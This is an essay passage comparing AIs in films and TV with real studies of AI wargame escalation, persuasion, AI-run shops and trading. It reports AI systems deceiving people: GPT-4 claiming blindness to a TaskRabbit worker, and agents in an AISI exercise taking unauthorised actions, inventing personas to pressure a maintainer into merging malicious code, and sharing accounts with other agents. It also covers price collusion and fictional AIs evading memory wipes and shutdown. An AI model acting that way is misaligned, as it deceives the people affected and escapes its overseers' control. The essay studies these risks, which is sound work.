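Payne found that threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from signals to strikes, and after only 18 percent of those involving tactical use. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Colossus would have had a hard time ruling these opponents, who could also answer with nuclear weapons. It can rule the people in the film by threat largely because it and Guardian control both arsenals, so nobody can threaten it back.

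Deadlines also made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have thought the model fairly restrained.

Earlier experiments found the same general tendency. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which five models ran eight imaginary countries through a 14-day crisis. The models chose from 27 actions, and every model escalated. Payne also cites a 2024 comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

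This may not reveal very much about a model with real authority. Nobody dies in a game, and a model may treat it as fiction. Payne's instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so some of the reckless play may simply have been the model playing that role as described.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test in which two invented countries compete for a resource called "oranium" and only one of them has nuclear weapons. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A model's behaviour in a game is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in command. Its refusals are not much more reassuring if a change of framing is enough to remove them.

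### Could a government build Colossus?

Sci-fi Interfaces finds most of the story believable but doubts that engineers would make their own machine impossible to unplug. But an off switch has military drawbacks. An enemy could capture it or bribe whoever guards it. A threat that its owner can cancel is also less frightening, and Colossus is meant to frighten the Soviet Union. Once there is a rival system, neither side wants to disconnect first. Handing over a decision and being unable to take it back therefore seems the most realistic part of the film.

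Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a state could instead pretend to have an automated system. Uncertainty about whether the system existed might be enough to make an enemy back down. This would bring some of the benefit without giving a machine control of anything, although the bluff could have dangers of its own.

One machine with sole control is much harder to believe in. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and even in 1970 China had some that neither Washington nor Moscow controlled. The plot works only if both superpowers make the same mistake at nearly the same time and leave no human crews with the power to refuse a launch. A real government that automated part of its arsenal would probably keep other weapons under human command, if only in case the computer broke down.

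## How do the two AIs in Person of Interest get people to work for them?

The two AIs in *Person of Interest* have to work in secret, unlike Colossus, which tells the whole world that it is in charge. They also can't threaten people with missiles for refusing to help. Some of their human proxies want a wage, and others want something to believe in. Many don't know that an AI is involved.

### The Machine and Samaritan

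Harold Finch, a reclusive billionaire, programs the Machine after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It uses electronic messages and surveillance footage from around the world to predict terrorism and murders. Government agents act on its warnings of terrorism but call ordinary murders irrelevant.

Finch's business partner, Nathan Ingram, can't bring himself to ignore the irrelevant cases, so he secretly arranges to receive them. Each arrives as a Social Security number, with no hint of whether the person will be the victim or the killer. The A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest*, a review of the episode "Zero Day", gives his record as five people saved and seven lost. The predictions are of little use without someone capable of acting on them. After Ingram dies in a government-arranged bombing, Finch carries on his work and recruits John Reese, a former CIA operative living on the streets. Finch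 tells Reese that he needs a purpose, according to Person of Interest Wiki's *Pilot*, a fan transcript of the first episode.

Samaritan began as a competing government project, which Congress cancelled because the Machine was ready first. Decima Technologies, a private intelligence firm run by former British spy John Greer, obtains it and switches it on. Its operators, unlike the Machine's, can aim it at any target. In the fourth season it begins to reshape society, sometimes by having people killed. The two AIs meet once, through human speakers (Samaritan's is a child), and disagree about whether people do better with free will or with firm guidance. Finch eventually turns to a computer virus to destroy Samaritan.

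### What the helpers know

The proxies in the series differ most in how much they know about their employer.

| What the person knows | Helping the Machine | Helping Samaritan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing out of the ordinary | Typists at a front company, a hired driver | Officials who announce a false election result |
| Somebody unseen is sending instructions | Harper Rose, a con artist | Claire Mahoney, a student, at first |
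| An AI is giving the orders | Finch, Reese and the hacker Root | Greer, the assassin Martine Rousseau, and Mahoney later |

People who don't know they are working for an AI are safe to use because they can't reveal it. But the AI can give them only jobs that look normal, since a strange request might make them ask questions. Someone who knows can improvise and will take larger risks, but can also change sides.

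A few characters think they are in charge of the AI they work for. The official known as Control runs the government's side of the Samaritan project and thinks she supervises it, although Greer has made her a figurehead. At the end of the fourth season, she finds that Samaritan has forged a memo in her name, and she tries to stop what looks like a plot to bomb the Supreme Court. Greer tells her that the apparent plot was a test to find people who ought to be eliminated and that she has failed it, and his men take her away.

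Control had already asked a senator to help her shut Samaritan down. He refused because he could not believe that Decima would plan an attack. Like the committee in *AI 2027*, he had a chance to stop an AI and did not take it.

### The typists

In "Zero Day", near the end of the second season, the Machine sends Finch the number of Ernest Thornhill, who owns a data-entry company. Thornhill's secretary says he is away on business. Finch gets in by posing as a computer technician and finds the staff typing pages of gibberish from printouts.

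miss-lapin's *Person of Interest: Zero Day* (2024), a recap on the forum FanFare, explains what the pages are. Finch had noticed the Machine becoming attached to him, as a child does to a parent, and had programmed it to delete its memories every midnight. The Machine found a way round this. It prints its memories before midnight, and the typists enter them again the next day. Thornhill does not exist. The Machine invented him, made his photograph by combining three others, and hired a staff who have never met him.

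A program can't sign a lease, employ anyone or own property, but Thornhill, an invented owner, can do all three on paper. He has been buying New York's payphones, and Finch guesses that the law requires a payphone owner to be a resident. The Machine will soon have to ring one of these payphones to give somebody full control of itself.

Thornhill's bank account opened six months earlier with a deposit of one penny, which the Machine has turned into $20 million. The money would have had to double about every six days, which is unrealistic. The typing is unrealistic too. A good typist manages perhaps 300 characters a minute, or 144,000 in an eight-hour day, so a hundred typists would need about 69 working days to enter one gigabyte. An ordinary phone holds far more than that.

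The employment arrangement is much easier to believe. Plenty of people have never met the owner of the company they work for, and someone who gets paid on time may not care what the gibberish is for. But the arrangement is fragile, because Finch sees that something is wrong just by looking at the pages, and any bored employee could have done the same.

It also endangers people who never agreed to take a risk. Thornhill has booked a car to collect him from the airport, and Decima, which believes he is real, blows up the car with a drone. The back seat is empty, but the driver, who thought he was doing an ordinary airport job, ends up in hospital.

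### A stolen election

In "Prophets", a fourth-season episode, the pollster Simon Lee predicts that the governor of New York will win re-election by 52 percent to 48. Instead, the governor's opponent, Michelle Perez, wins by the same margin. Lee insists that somebody rigged the vote, and Samaritan has in fact tampered with the election data.

Finch's team assumes that Samaritan wants Perez in office, so they try to blackmail her into resigning. But she collapses and dies at a public ceremony. Rousseau has killed her on Samaritan's behalf. Her deputy, Nick Dawson, becomes governor, and Greer visits him. Dawson needs to deal only with Greer, who seems to him to be an ordinary human adviser.

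Very few of the people involved in the plan need to know about Samaritan. Officials announce the result the computers give them, and once the winner is murdered, the rules of succession put the deputy in office. Voters and journalists spend the campaign examining the two candidates for governor and pay much less attention to the deputy. Samaritan gives the murder, the riskiest step, to someone who knows she works for it.

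Lee is a threat because he has noticed the discrepancy. Samaritan orders his death, and Finch saves him by persuading Lee that his figures were wrong. Lee can believe this because polls do sometimes miss by several points, which would also help to hide a real fraud. Fraud would be harder where voters mark paper ballots, because officials can recount them. Samaritan would then need helpers in many counting rooms, and each would have to know that something was going on.

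Finch's side behaves little better than Samaritan in this episode. It tries to blackmail one person and lies to another, and the lie leaves Lee doubting work that was correct.

### Recruits and believers

Claire Mahoney, a gifted student who has dropped out of college, enters the series in "Nautilus", three episodes before the election. She is following a trail of difficult puzzles marked with a nautilus shell, unaware that Samaritan set them to find recruits. The puzzles select people who are clever, persistent and willing to follow a stranger's instructions. Finch warns her to stop, but she continues and joins Samaritan. She later asks Finch to help her escape, but her request is a trap.

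Her recruitment is believable because each step is small. Solving a puzzle commits her to nothing. By the time the instructions become dangerous, she has put so much into the game that giving up would mean admitting she had wasted her time. Samaritan also offers her a new purpose after she has lost her old one, as Finch did for Reese. But Reese, unlike her, meets his recruiter and can ask him questions.

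The Machine tends to help people before it asks anything of them, and someone whose life it has saved has good reason to trust its next message, even without knowing who sent it. At the end of the series, it has a second team in Washington: a technology billionaire, a former soldier and Harper Rose. It had once flagged all three as about to be involved in a killing. Rose was carrying out anonymous instructions before she joined.

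The Machine doesn't have to recruit Root, a hacker and contract killer who is already obsessed with it. She wants to free it, and in "Zero Day" she threatens to murder Finch's former fiancée to get access to it. The Machine later makes her its main human representative. Greer is just as devoted to Samaritan and eventually sacrifices his life in an attempt to kill Finch. Their belief makes them both far more useful than people who work only for money, but an AI could hardly count on finding such followers whenever it needed them.

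### Hiding in the power grid

During the second season, the Machine secretly arranges for people to move it out of the government's reach. Finch and Root don't learn where it went until "YHWH", the last episode of the fourth season, when they reach an electrical substation in Brooklyn and realise that it has spread itself through the nation's power grid. Samaritan is shrinking the Machine by cutting the power, first on the West Coast and then elsewhere.

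The series' main use of infrastructure is to hide the Machine in the power grid. The grid is a good hiding place because no single building houses the Machine, so no one can raid it, and nobody can turn the grid off for long without causing a disaster. Samaritan can hurt the Machine only by causing blackouts. The engineers who keep the electricity running also keep the Machine running without knowing it is there, so they are human proxies too.

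The technical side is vague. Power lines can carry some data, but they don't do calculations, so the Machine would need a very large number of computers attached to them. People would have to make, install and repair those computers, and others would probably wonder why they were there.

To save itself, the Machine has Finch and Root steal night-vision goggles from gangsters, then collect a data-compression program and memory chips from Caleb Phipps, whom Finch helped when Phipps was a teenager. A delivery man who knows only the address then brings 15 laptops for Finch to the substation. Finch and Root now learn that they must use the equipment to fit the Machine's core into a briefcase before the power fails. They know they are working for the Machine, but they do most of the job without knowing its plan.

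### Can an AI talk people into things?

Real AI is already very good at changing people's minds in a short typed conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, and the institute supported the study.

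In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, and then rated the proposal again. The persuader was either a human or one of several leading AI models, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

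The human debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation, and the best performers in most of the groups could win up to £1,000. The figures below are points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
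| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI in that experiment alone, so its two figures don't add up to quite the same total as the others. The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their results improved so little that it could have been chance.

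The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from volume. Its average reply ran to 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were very bad at telling which persuaders were making things up.

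In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

This is strong evidence that an AI can get small favours from strangers, but weaker evidence about a case like Claire Mahoney's. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk with somebody they didn't know. Giving pennies to a charity is safe and pleasant, whereas most people would hesitate to break into an office or lie to the police. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that people may be harder for an AI to sway when its rival is someone they already trust, and that spoken conversations might turn out differently.

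### Hiring a stranger, pressing a volunteer

An AI that can pay people may not need to persuade them. In 2023, OpenAI described a test in which its model GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people do odd jobs for money. When the worker asked, half-jokingly, whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a visual impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Human testers helped the model with parts of the exercise, so it was far from acting independently. But the worker was still the simplest kind of human proxy, doing a normal paid task for a customer that had lied about what it was.

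A more serious case came three years later, and nobody had asked the AI to deceive anyone. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July 2026, in which AI agents using seven different models had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

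In the worst run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. A person called a maintainer has to approve each change. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press one maintainer for approval. The maintainer refused.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had given the warning. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, the agent argued with Demir from one account, then used a second to pose as a satisfied user who had checked the code and found it helpful. Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI, and he began to doubt himself because two people seemed to disagree with him. He tested the code safely, with help from an Anthropic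 model, and confirmed that he had been right.

The people the agent invented to make it seem to have supporters resemble Ernest Thornhill, who exists so that the Machine can own things. One of the agents also left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts, much as each day's Machine in "Zero Day" picks up what the previous day's Machine left on paper.

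AISI has good reasons for advising caution in interpreting the incident. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. Some of the instructions contained a mistake that made the challenge look impossible by legitimate means. AISI also can't be sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Its investigation has found no real-world harm. Still, the agents were only trying to finish a test, and deceiving strangers was one of the methods they came up with.

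The outcome is mildly encouraging evidence that human proxies can resist. But the maintainer's job was to be suspicious of proposed changes, and an observant volunteer helped him, while the typists in "Zero Day" have no such duty. AISI says that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people paying attention, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

### One favour or years of service

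Samaritan keeps people working for it for years, but there is much weaker evidence that persuasion lasts that long. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants. In the three experiments on policy, 2,782 people rated the proposals again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. In the charity experiment, neither an AI nor a canvasser had any detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

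So one good conversation doesn't turn someone into a follower. An AI could talk to the same person every day, but nobody yet knows whether the effect would build up or wear off. The study is no guide here, because its conversations were meant to change opinions and no one was trying to build a relationship.

Pay is a more dependable way of keeping people. The typists don't have to believe in Thornhill's company, and they will keep coming to work as long as they are paid. Most human organisations keep their staff this way, and an AI with money could do the same. It would have to deal with sick leave, tax forms and quarrels between colleagues, which the series leaves out, but a company can hire a human manager for that, and the manager need not know who owns the company either.

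An AI might also avoid using the same people for long. If a job breaks down into a hundred small errands, a hundred strangers could each do one and forget about it. But somebody has to coordinate them when a parcel goes missing or a contractor arrives at the wrong address, and each new stranger might notice something. As with the secret disarmament in *Colossus*, small risks add up. If each errand has a 1 percent chance of being reported, the chance of at least one report over 100 errands is about 63 percent.

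One report may not matter much if the police can't connect it with anything. In the series, Samaritan can usually predict a report and kill the person making it before it does any damage. To do the same, a real AI would need far more information about the people around it than any system is known to have today.

### If the AI doesn't know everything

Both AIs in the series can see through almost any camera, listen to almost any phone and predict what people will do next. This makes every method above much easier, because an AI that knows who is lonely, who is in debt and who has a secret can choose the right person and approach. When Lee hides in a hotel, Finch has to shut down the cameras and cut off the internet in his room. Lee then borrows a maid's phone, and Samaritan finds him at once.

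Gathering that much data is more believable than predicting from it so well. Planned murder is rare, which makes it very hard to predict without flagging large numbers of innocent people. In a city of eight million with one planned murder a day, a system that caught every killer and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000 each day would still produce about 80 false alarms for every real one. Reese could not follow 81 people a day, but the Machine usually gives him one number at a time, and that person is nearly always about to be involved in violence.

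The same problem would affect an AI looking for helpers. Suppose one person in 10,000 would commit a crime for an anonymous caller. If the AI's test for such people were 99 percent accurate, about 99 of every 100 people it picked would refuse, and some of them would call the police. Samaritan's puzzles are a better approach because people who dislike taking instructions from a stranger drop out on their own, and the early puzzles give them nothing worth reporting.

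The agent in AISI's exercise shows how an AI with imperfect knowledge can go wrong. It was skilled enough to invent people and argue on their behalf, but SC Media reports that it had mistaken a real developer's projects for a way into a target on the simulated network. Deceiving him could not have helped it finish the exercise.

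## How does the AI in Transcendence turn money into physical power?

Will Caster, the AI in *Transcendence* (2014), makes the money, and his wife, Evelyn, uses it to buy land and hire builders. She also signs the contracts. Will begins the film as a human researcher and spends most of it as a program that Evelyn believes is still her husband. She is his most important helper, whereas Samaritan has to search among millions of strangers for people who will work for it.

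### From the stock market to a desert town

The Casters have little interest in business at first. The risk researcher Seth Baum notes in *Film Review* (2014) that they refuse public funding and that Will looks down on commercial spin-offs. Then a member of an anti-technology group, Revolutionary Independence From Technology (RIFT), shoots Will with a bullet containing radioactive polonium, which leaves him about a month to live. Evelyn copies his mind into quantum processors stolen from their laboratory. When RIFT finds her hiding place, she connects the copy to the internet just before the group destroys the equipment.

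Will makes millions overnight by high-speed trading, according to The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society. He also takes over surveillance cameras and the FBI's computers to help the agency catch RIFT's members. Mind Matters' *Transcendence* (2022) describes how he fills Evelyn's bank account and directs her to Brightwood, a dying desert town.

There, Evelyn hires a local construction boss, Martin. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2014) describes a large crew of construction workers building an underground data centre with miles of quantum processors. A field of solar panels powers it. Over about two years, Will uses robot workstations in the laboratories to develop "nanites", microscopic particles that can rebuild any material.

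The particles cure blindness and lameness, and The Washington Times (2014) compares the site to Lourdes because of its pilgrims. Treated people also become extremely strong, and Will can control them. RIFT posts a video of one man easily lifting an 800-pound object, hoping to frighten the public, but as Baum notes, the video attracts new volunteers instead. By the end, the particles are spreading around the world in the wind and rain.

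Until the particles work, nearly everyone who helps Will is doing a normal job. The builders know that a wealthy woman is paying them to build a data centre, and in a town with hardly any other work, they have little reason to ask why. Evelyn plays the same role as Ernest Thornhill, the invented company owner in *Person of Interest*, but she is much better at it because she is a real person who can meet a bank manager or answer a doubtful contractor's questions.

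The treatment turns Will's helpers from people who carry out his requests into bodies he can use. He speaks to Evelyn through Martin and tells her he can touch her now, using Martin's body much as VIKI uses the household robots in *I, Robot*. From then on, *Transcendence* is closer to a story about a robot uprising than to one about money.

### Where known science runs out

The business part of the plot comes between two inventions, one at each end.

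| Step | What Will relies on | Possible with known science? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving his mind into a computer | Evelyn, electrodes, quantum processors | No |
| Making money | Electronic markets, Evelyn's bank account | Yes, though a fortune in one night is doubtful |
| Building the site | Evelyn, Martin, paid workers | Yes |
| Doing research there | Robot workstations, solar power | Yes, but slowly |
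| Healing and controlling people | Self-copying particles | No |

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, found the first step, uploading Will's mind, the least believable. In The World's *Scientists are starting to worry about ‘conscious’ machines* (2014), he points out that the film's researchers attach perhaps 25 electrodes to Will's scalp and drill into his brain a little, although a brain has billions of neurons and trillions of connections. The neuroscientist Christof Koch added that nobody could yet accurately simulate a worm with 302 nerve cells. Researchers have since mapped the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

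An AI that a company had trained in the usual way, rather than uploaded from Will Caster's mind, could trade shares and order a data centre just as well. But it would not have Evelyn's devotion, and would have to find someone else willing to put their name to its trades and orders.

The particles are a bigger problem, because Will's power over people depends on them. Barney Pell, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, wrote when the film came out that its self-organising particles might well violate the laws of physics. The New Atlantis traces them to the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed microscopic robots that would rearrange matter one molecule at a time and build copies of themselves. Living cells copy themselves, which gives the idea some support. But wounds take days or weeks to heal, and if flesh could repair itself instantly, some animals would probably have evolved to do so. Particles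 that rebuilt a body in seconds would also need a source of energy, and the heat they gave off would cook the tissue around them.

Screenwriter Jack Paglen gave a simpler explanation in the Motion Picture Association's *A Silicon God* (2014). Asked how Will could heal living matter, he said that Will's intelligence grows from one second to the next, and quoted Arthur C. Clarke's remark that sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. That is reasonable for a film, but it doesn't describe a mechanism. Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that orders proteins from laboratories also lacks a mechanism for its last two steps.

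Money alone therefore gets Will only as far as the laboratory. Anyone with enough of it could buy the land, put up the solar panels and fill a basement with robots, but the resulting research centre might take decades to discover anything useful. Without the particles, Will would have the power of a large employer in a small town. The mayor would return his calls and many families would depend on his wages, but he couldn't make anyone fight for him.

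Russell still thought the film's basic worry was sound. *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article he wrote with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists, imagines AI "outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing human researchers, out-manipulating human leaders" and developing weapons that people cannot understand. Will does the first two in that order. The rest of his plan depends on outsmarting markets, but the article gives no reason to think that would be easy.

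### Why one night of trading would not pay for it

William Favre Slater III, commenting on a review in The Hoya, Georgetown University's student newspaper, recalled that Evelyn's new wealth in the film was $38 million and said he had once managed a data centre that cost about $1.25 billion to build. If Evelyn's data centre cost a similar amount, the night's profits would cover about 3 percent of it, and she also had to pay for the solar farm and the town.

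Will would have to double the $38 million five times to reach $1.2 billion. That would be hard to do within a week, even for an AI that had made its first fortune overnight, because a large order moves the price against whoever places it. A buyer first takes the shares on offer at the lowest price, then has to pay a little more for the next ones, and so on.

Suppose a share costs $100 and Will knows for certain that it will be worth $101 this afternoon, when everyone else hears some good news. Every 10,000 shares he buys push the price up by 10 cents. To be generous, assume he can later sell all of them at exactly $101.

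| Shares he buys | Average price he pays | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100.05 | $9,500 |
| 50,000 | $100.25 | $37,500 |
| 100,000 | $100.50 | $50,000 |
| 150,000 | $100.75 | $37,500 |
| 200,000 | $101.00 | $0 |
| 250,000 | $101.25 | −$62,500 |

Will can't make more than $50,000 here, even with perfect knowledge and unlimited money. If his selling pushes the price down as much as his buying pushed it up, the most he can make is $25,000. At $50,000 each, he would need 760 equally good opportunities to make $38 million and 25,000 to make $1.25 billion. Other firms' programs search for the same opportunities, and each disappears once someone uses it.

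The numbers are invented, and in real markets doubling the size of an order usually less than doubles its effect on the price. Some markets, such as currencies, which trade through the night, are so large that a few million dollars hardly affect them. So $38 million is not absurd for an AI that can predict prices and borrow money to bet with, but doing the same on a much larger scale is less believable.

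The best human record belongs to the Medallion Fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, which reportedly earned about 66 percent a year before fees over three decades, using computer models. At that rate, $38 million would take nearly seven years to become $1.25 billion. The fund has also repeatedly paid out profits to avoid growing too large to trade well. In Robert Harris's novel *The Fear Index* (2011), a hedge fund earns 83 percent a year from VIXAL-4, a machine that, as the critic John Menick describes it, exists only to survive by accumulating money. At that rate, the same growth would take almost six years.

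Will might have done better to raise money from investors, although trading brings less scrutiny. He is famous enough to have been on the cover of *Wired*, and a company that could cure blindness would have no trouble raising a billion dollars. Investors would want to visit the laboratory and see accounts, and some would want a seat on the board. With trading profits, he would mainly have to answer to the tax authorities.

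### AI agents that run shops

Real AI agents have run much smaller businesses. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the shopkeeper Claudius and the experiment Project Vend. In instructions that Simon Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, they told Claudius to make a profit by stocking products from wholesalers and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

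Claudius relied on people for physical work, much as in the padlock order. Employees asked for products through the office chat system, and Claudius found suppliers and set prices. Retailers delivered the goods and people from Andon Labs handled the stock, according to The Decoder.

Claudius was a poor shopkeeper. It turned down $100 for a product worth $15, and employees talked it into selling expensive tungsten cubes for a fraction of their value. According to VendingMarketWatch's *Can AI run a successful vending business?*, Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It once announced that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. But Claudius was good at finding unusual products, and it refused when employees tried to trick it into stocking sensitive items.

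The second phase went much better. Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius software to keep track of customers, and added machines in New York and London. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks became rare, but that a wide gap remains between a capable agent and a completely robust one. The Decoder adds that people could still manipulate Claudius and that it got into legal difficulties. For example, it was ready to agree to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price, until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

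Less friendly customers did more damage. The Wall Street Journal put one agent in charge of a kiosk in its offices and made a second agent the kiosk's chief executive. Futurism reports that the agents, which started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Agents that a few journalists could bankrupt were far from able to buy a town, but development has been quick since then. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how, by June 2026, Andon Labs had gone from the office vending machine to AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

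Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation, which makes the models easier to compare. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version in which a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The model starts with $500 and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers demanding refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs calculates that a good strategy would make about $63,000.

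*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports a later experiment in which three models competed for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. This isn't directly comparable with the $63,000, because rivals on the same street take one another's customers. Even so, about 3,400 such businesses would need a year to match what Will makes in one night. An AI could run 3,400 copies of itself, but it would also need 3,400 vending machines and people to fill them.

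Trading needs no deliveries, so it might suit an AI better. In autumn 2025, a start-up called Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency contracts. After just over two weeks, the best model had gained about 22 percent, but four of the six had lost money, two of them more than half. The contest was short and borrowed money magnified every gain and loss, so the results can't separate skill from luck. Newer models might do better, but they will be trading against firms that use equally new models.

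### Crashing a market instead

In "If-Then-Else", a fourth-season episode of *Person of Interest*, Samaritan attacks the New York Stock Exchange, and share prices plunge. Finch's team goes to the exchange to repair the damage, where operatives from Decima, the firm that works for Samaritan, ambush them. Meanwhile their colleague Sameen Shaw is on a subway train, following a man who has the security codes they need, when another passenger threatens to set off a bomb.

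Most of the episode shows the simulations the Machine runs in the few moments it has to choose a plan. Finch dies in one, and in another Reese detonates a grenade that kills everyone in the room. The Machine picks a plan in which the team stabilises the market and Shaw talks the bomber out of detonating the bomb, though the team's chance of getting out alive is only 2.07 percent. Shaw then arrives with explosives, which raises the chance to 22.48 percent. She stays behind so that the others can escape, and Samaritan's assassin shoots her.

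Samaritan's method is almost the opposite of Will's. Will needs the market to keep working because he wants its money and then has to spend it, and he would prefer that nobody noticed his trades. Everyone notices Samaritan's attack, and Samaritan gains nothing it can spend. Instead, it gains a threat it can use again and draws its enemies into a building where it has people waiting for them. Will needs an account, which any adult can open, while Samaritan needs access to some of the best-protected computers in New York.

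Trading programs have already caused sudden market crashes without anyone intending it. On 6 May 2010, a fund company used an automated program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. US regulators found that the program adjusted its selling speed to trading volume, regardless of price. Fast-trading firms passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, about 9 percent, and some shares briefly sold for a cent. Prosecutors later blamed part of the instability on a British trader who had been placing fake orders.

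This "flash crash" ended when the exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers came back, and prices recovered most of their losses within about half an hour. The exchanges then cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. In a real version of "If-Then-Else", officials would presumably close the market and work out who owned what from the records. The New York Stock Exchange closed for almost a week after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then reopened. An attacker would do more lasting harm by corrupting the ownership records and their backups, but would need far more access to do so.

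A faulty program can also ruin its owner without crashing the market. In late July 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital began installing new software on its eight servers but missed one. On 1 August, old code on that server sent millions of unintended orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, partly because its own orders kept pushing prices against it. An AI trading in secret could suffer similar losses and, unlike Knight, would have no regulator to appeal to and no friendly investors to rescue it.

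### Programs that learn not to compete

An AI could also make money by colluding with other sellers to keep prices high. If every seller on a street does this, they all do well at their customers' expense. In most countries, it is illegal for people to make such an agreement. The models in Andon Labs' competition began coordinating prices by email when they learned that their machines would stand on the same busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it, according to Vending Times, so the price-fixing seems to have been done rather badly. Andon Labs had instructed models in the benchmark to do whatever it took to maximise their balance, which partly explains the collusion.

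Trading programs may be able to cooperate without communicating. In a 2025 paper, the economists Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji let simple AI traders learn by trial and error in a simulated market. The traders learned to compete less with one another and made higher profits, though nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not exchange messages. In some conditions, they learned to punish any trader that traded more aggressively. In others, they all became too cautious after bad results, which had a similar effect. It is unclear how well these findings apply to real markets, where new traders can enter and undercut the rest.

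Silent cooperation of this kind would earn an AI like Will a modest income, and it would be hard to prosecute because there would be no agreement for investigators to find. It wouldn't remove the limit on large orders.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described a more alarming possibility in April 2025. A trading model might learn that it makes more money when markets are in trouble, and then act to make trouble more likely, without anyone intending it to. The committee did not report an actual case. If a model did this, it would be earning money, as Will does, by causing damage, as Samaritan does. Its size would then be an advantage, because the price movements that reduce a large trader's profits also let it start a panic.

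## How does the Entity in Mission: Impossible use networks, forgery and followers?

In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), which tell one story, the Entity breaks into networks, feeds people false information and uses followers for physical tasks. It takes over equipment that governments have already built, so, unlike Will Caster, it doesn't have to buy land or hire builders.

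### From one submarine to the world's arsenals

The story begins aboard the *Sevastopol*, a new Russian stealth submarine in the Bering Sea. The Entity makes the crew believe an enemy is attacking, and they fire a torpedo that turns round and sinks their own submarine, killing everyone aboard. Denlinger, the US director of national intelligence, later reveals that the Entity began as a cyberweapon. Its makers meant it to sabotage the *Sevastopol* as a test, and then it stopped obeying them.

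By the time the agent Ethan Hunt hears of it, the Entity can get into defence, intelligence and financial networks around the world. American agencies have rooms full of typists copying digital records onto paper before the Entity can alter them. *Person of Interest* also has typists, but they preserve the memory of its AI, the Machine.

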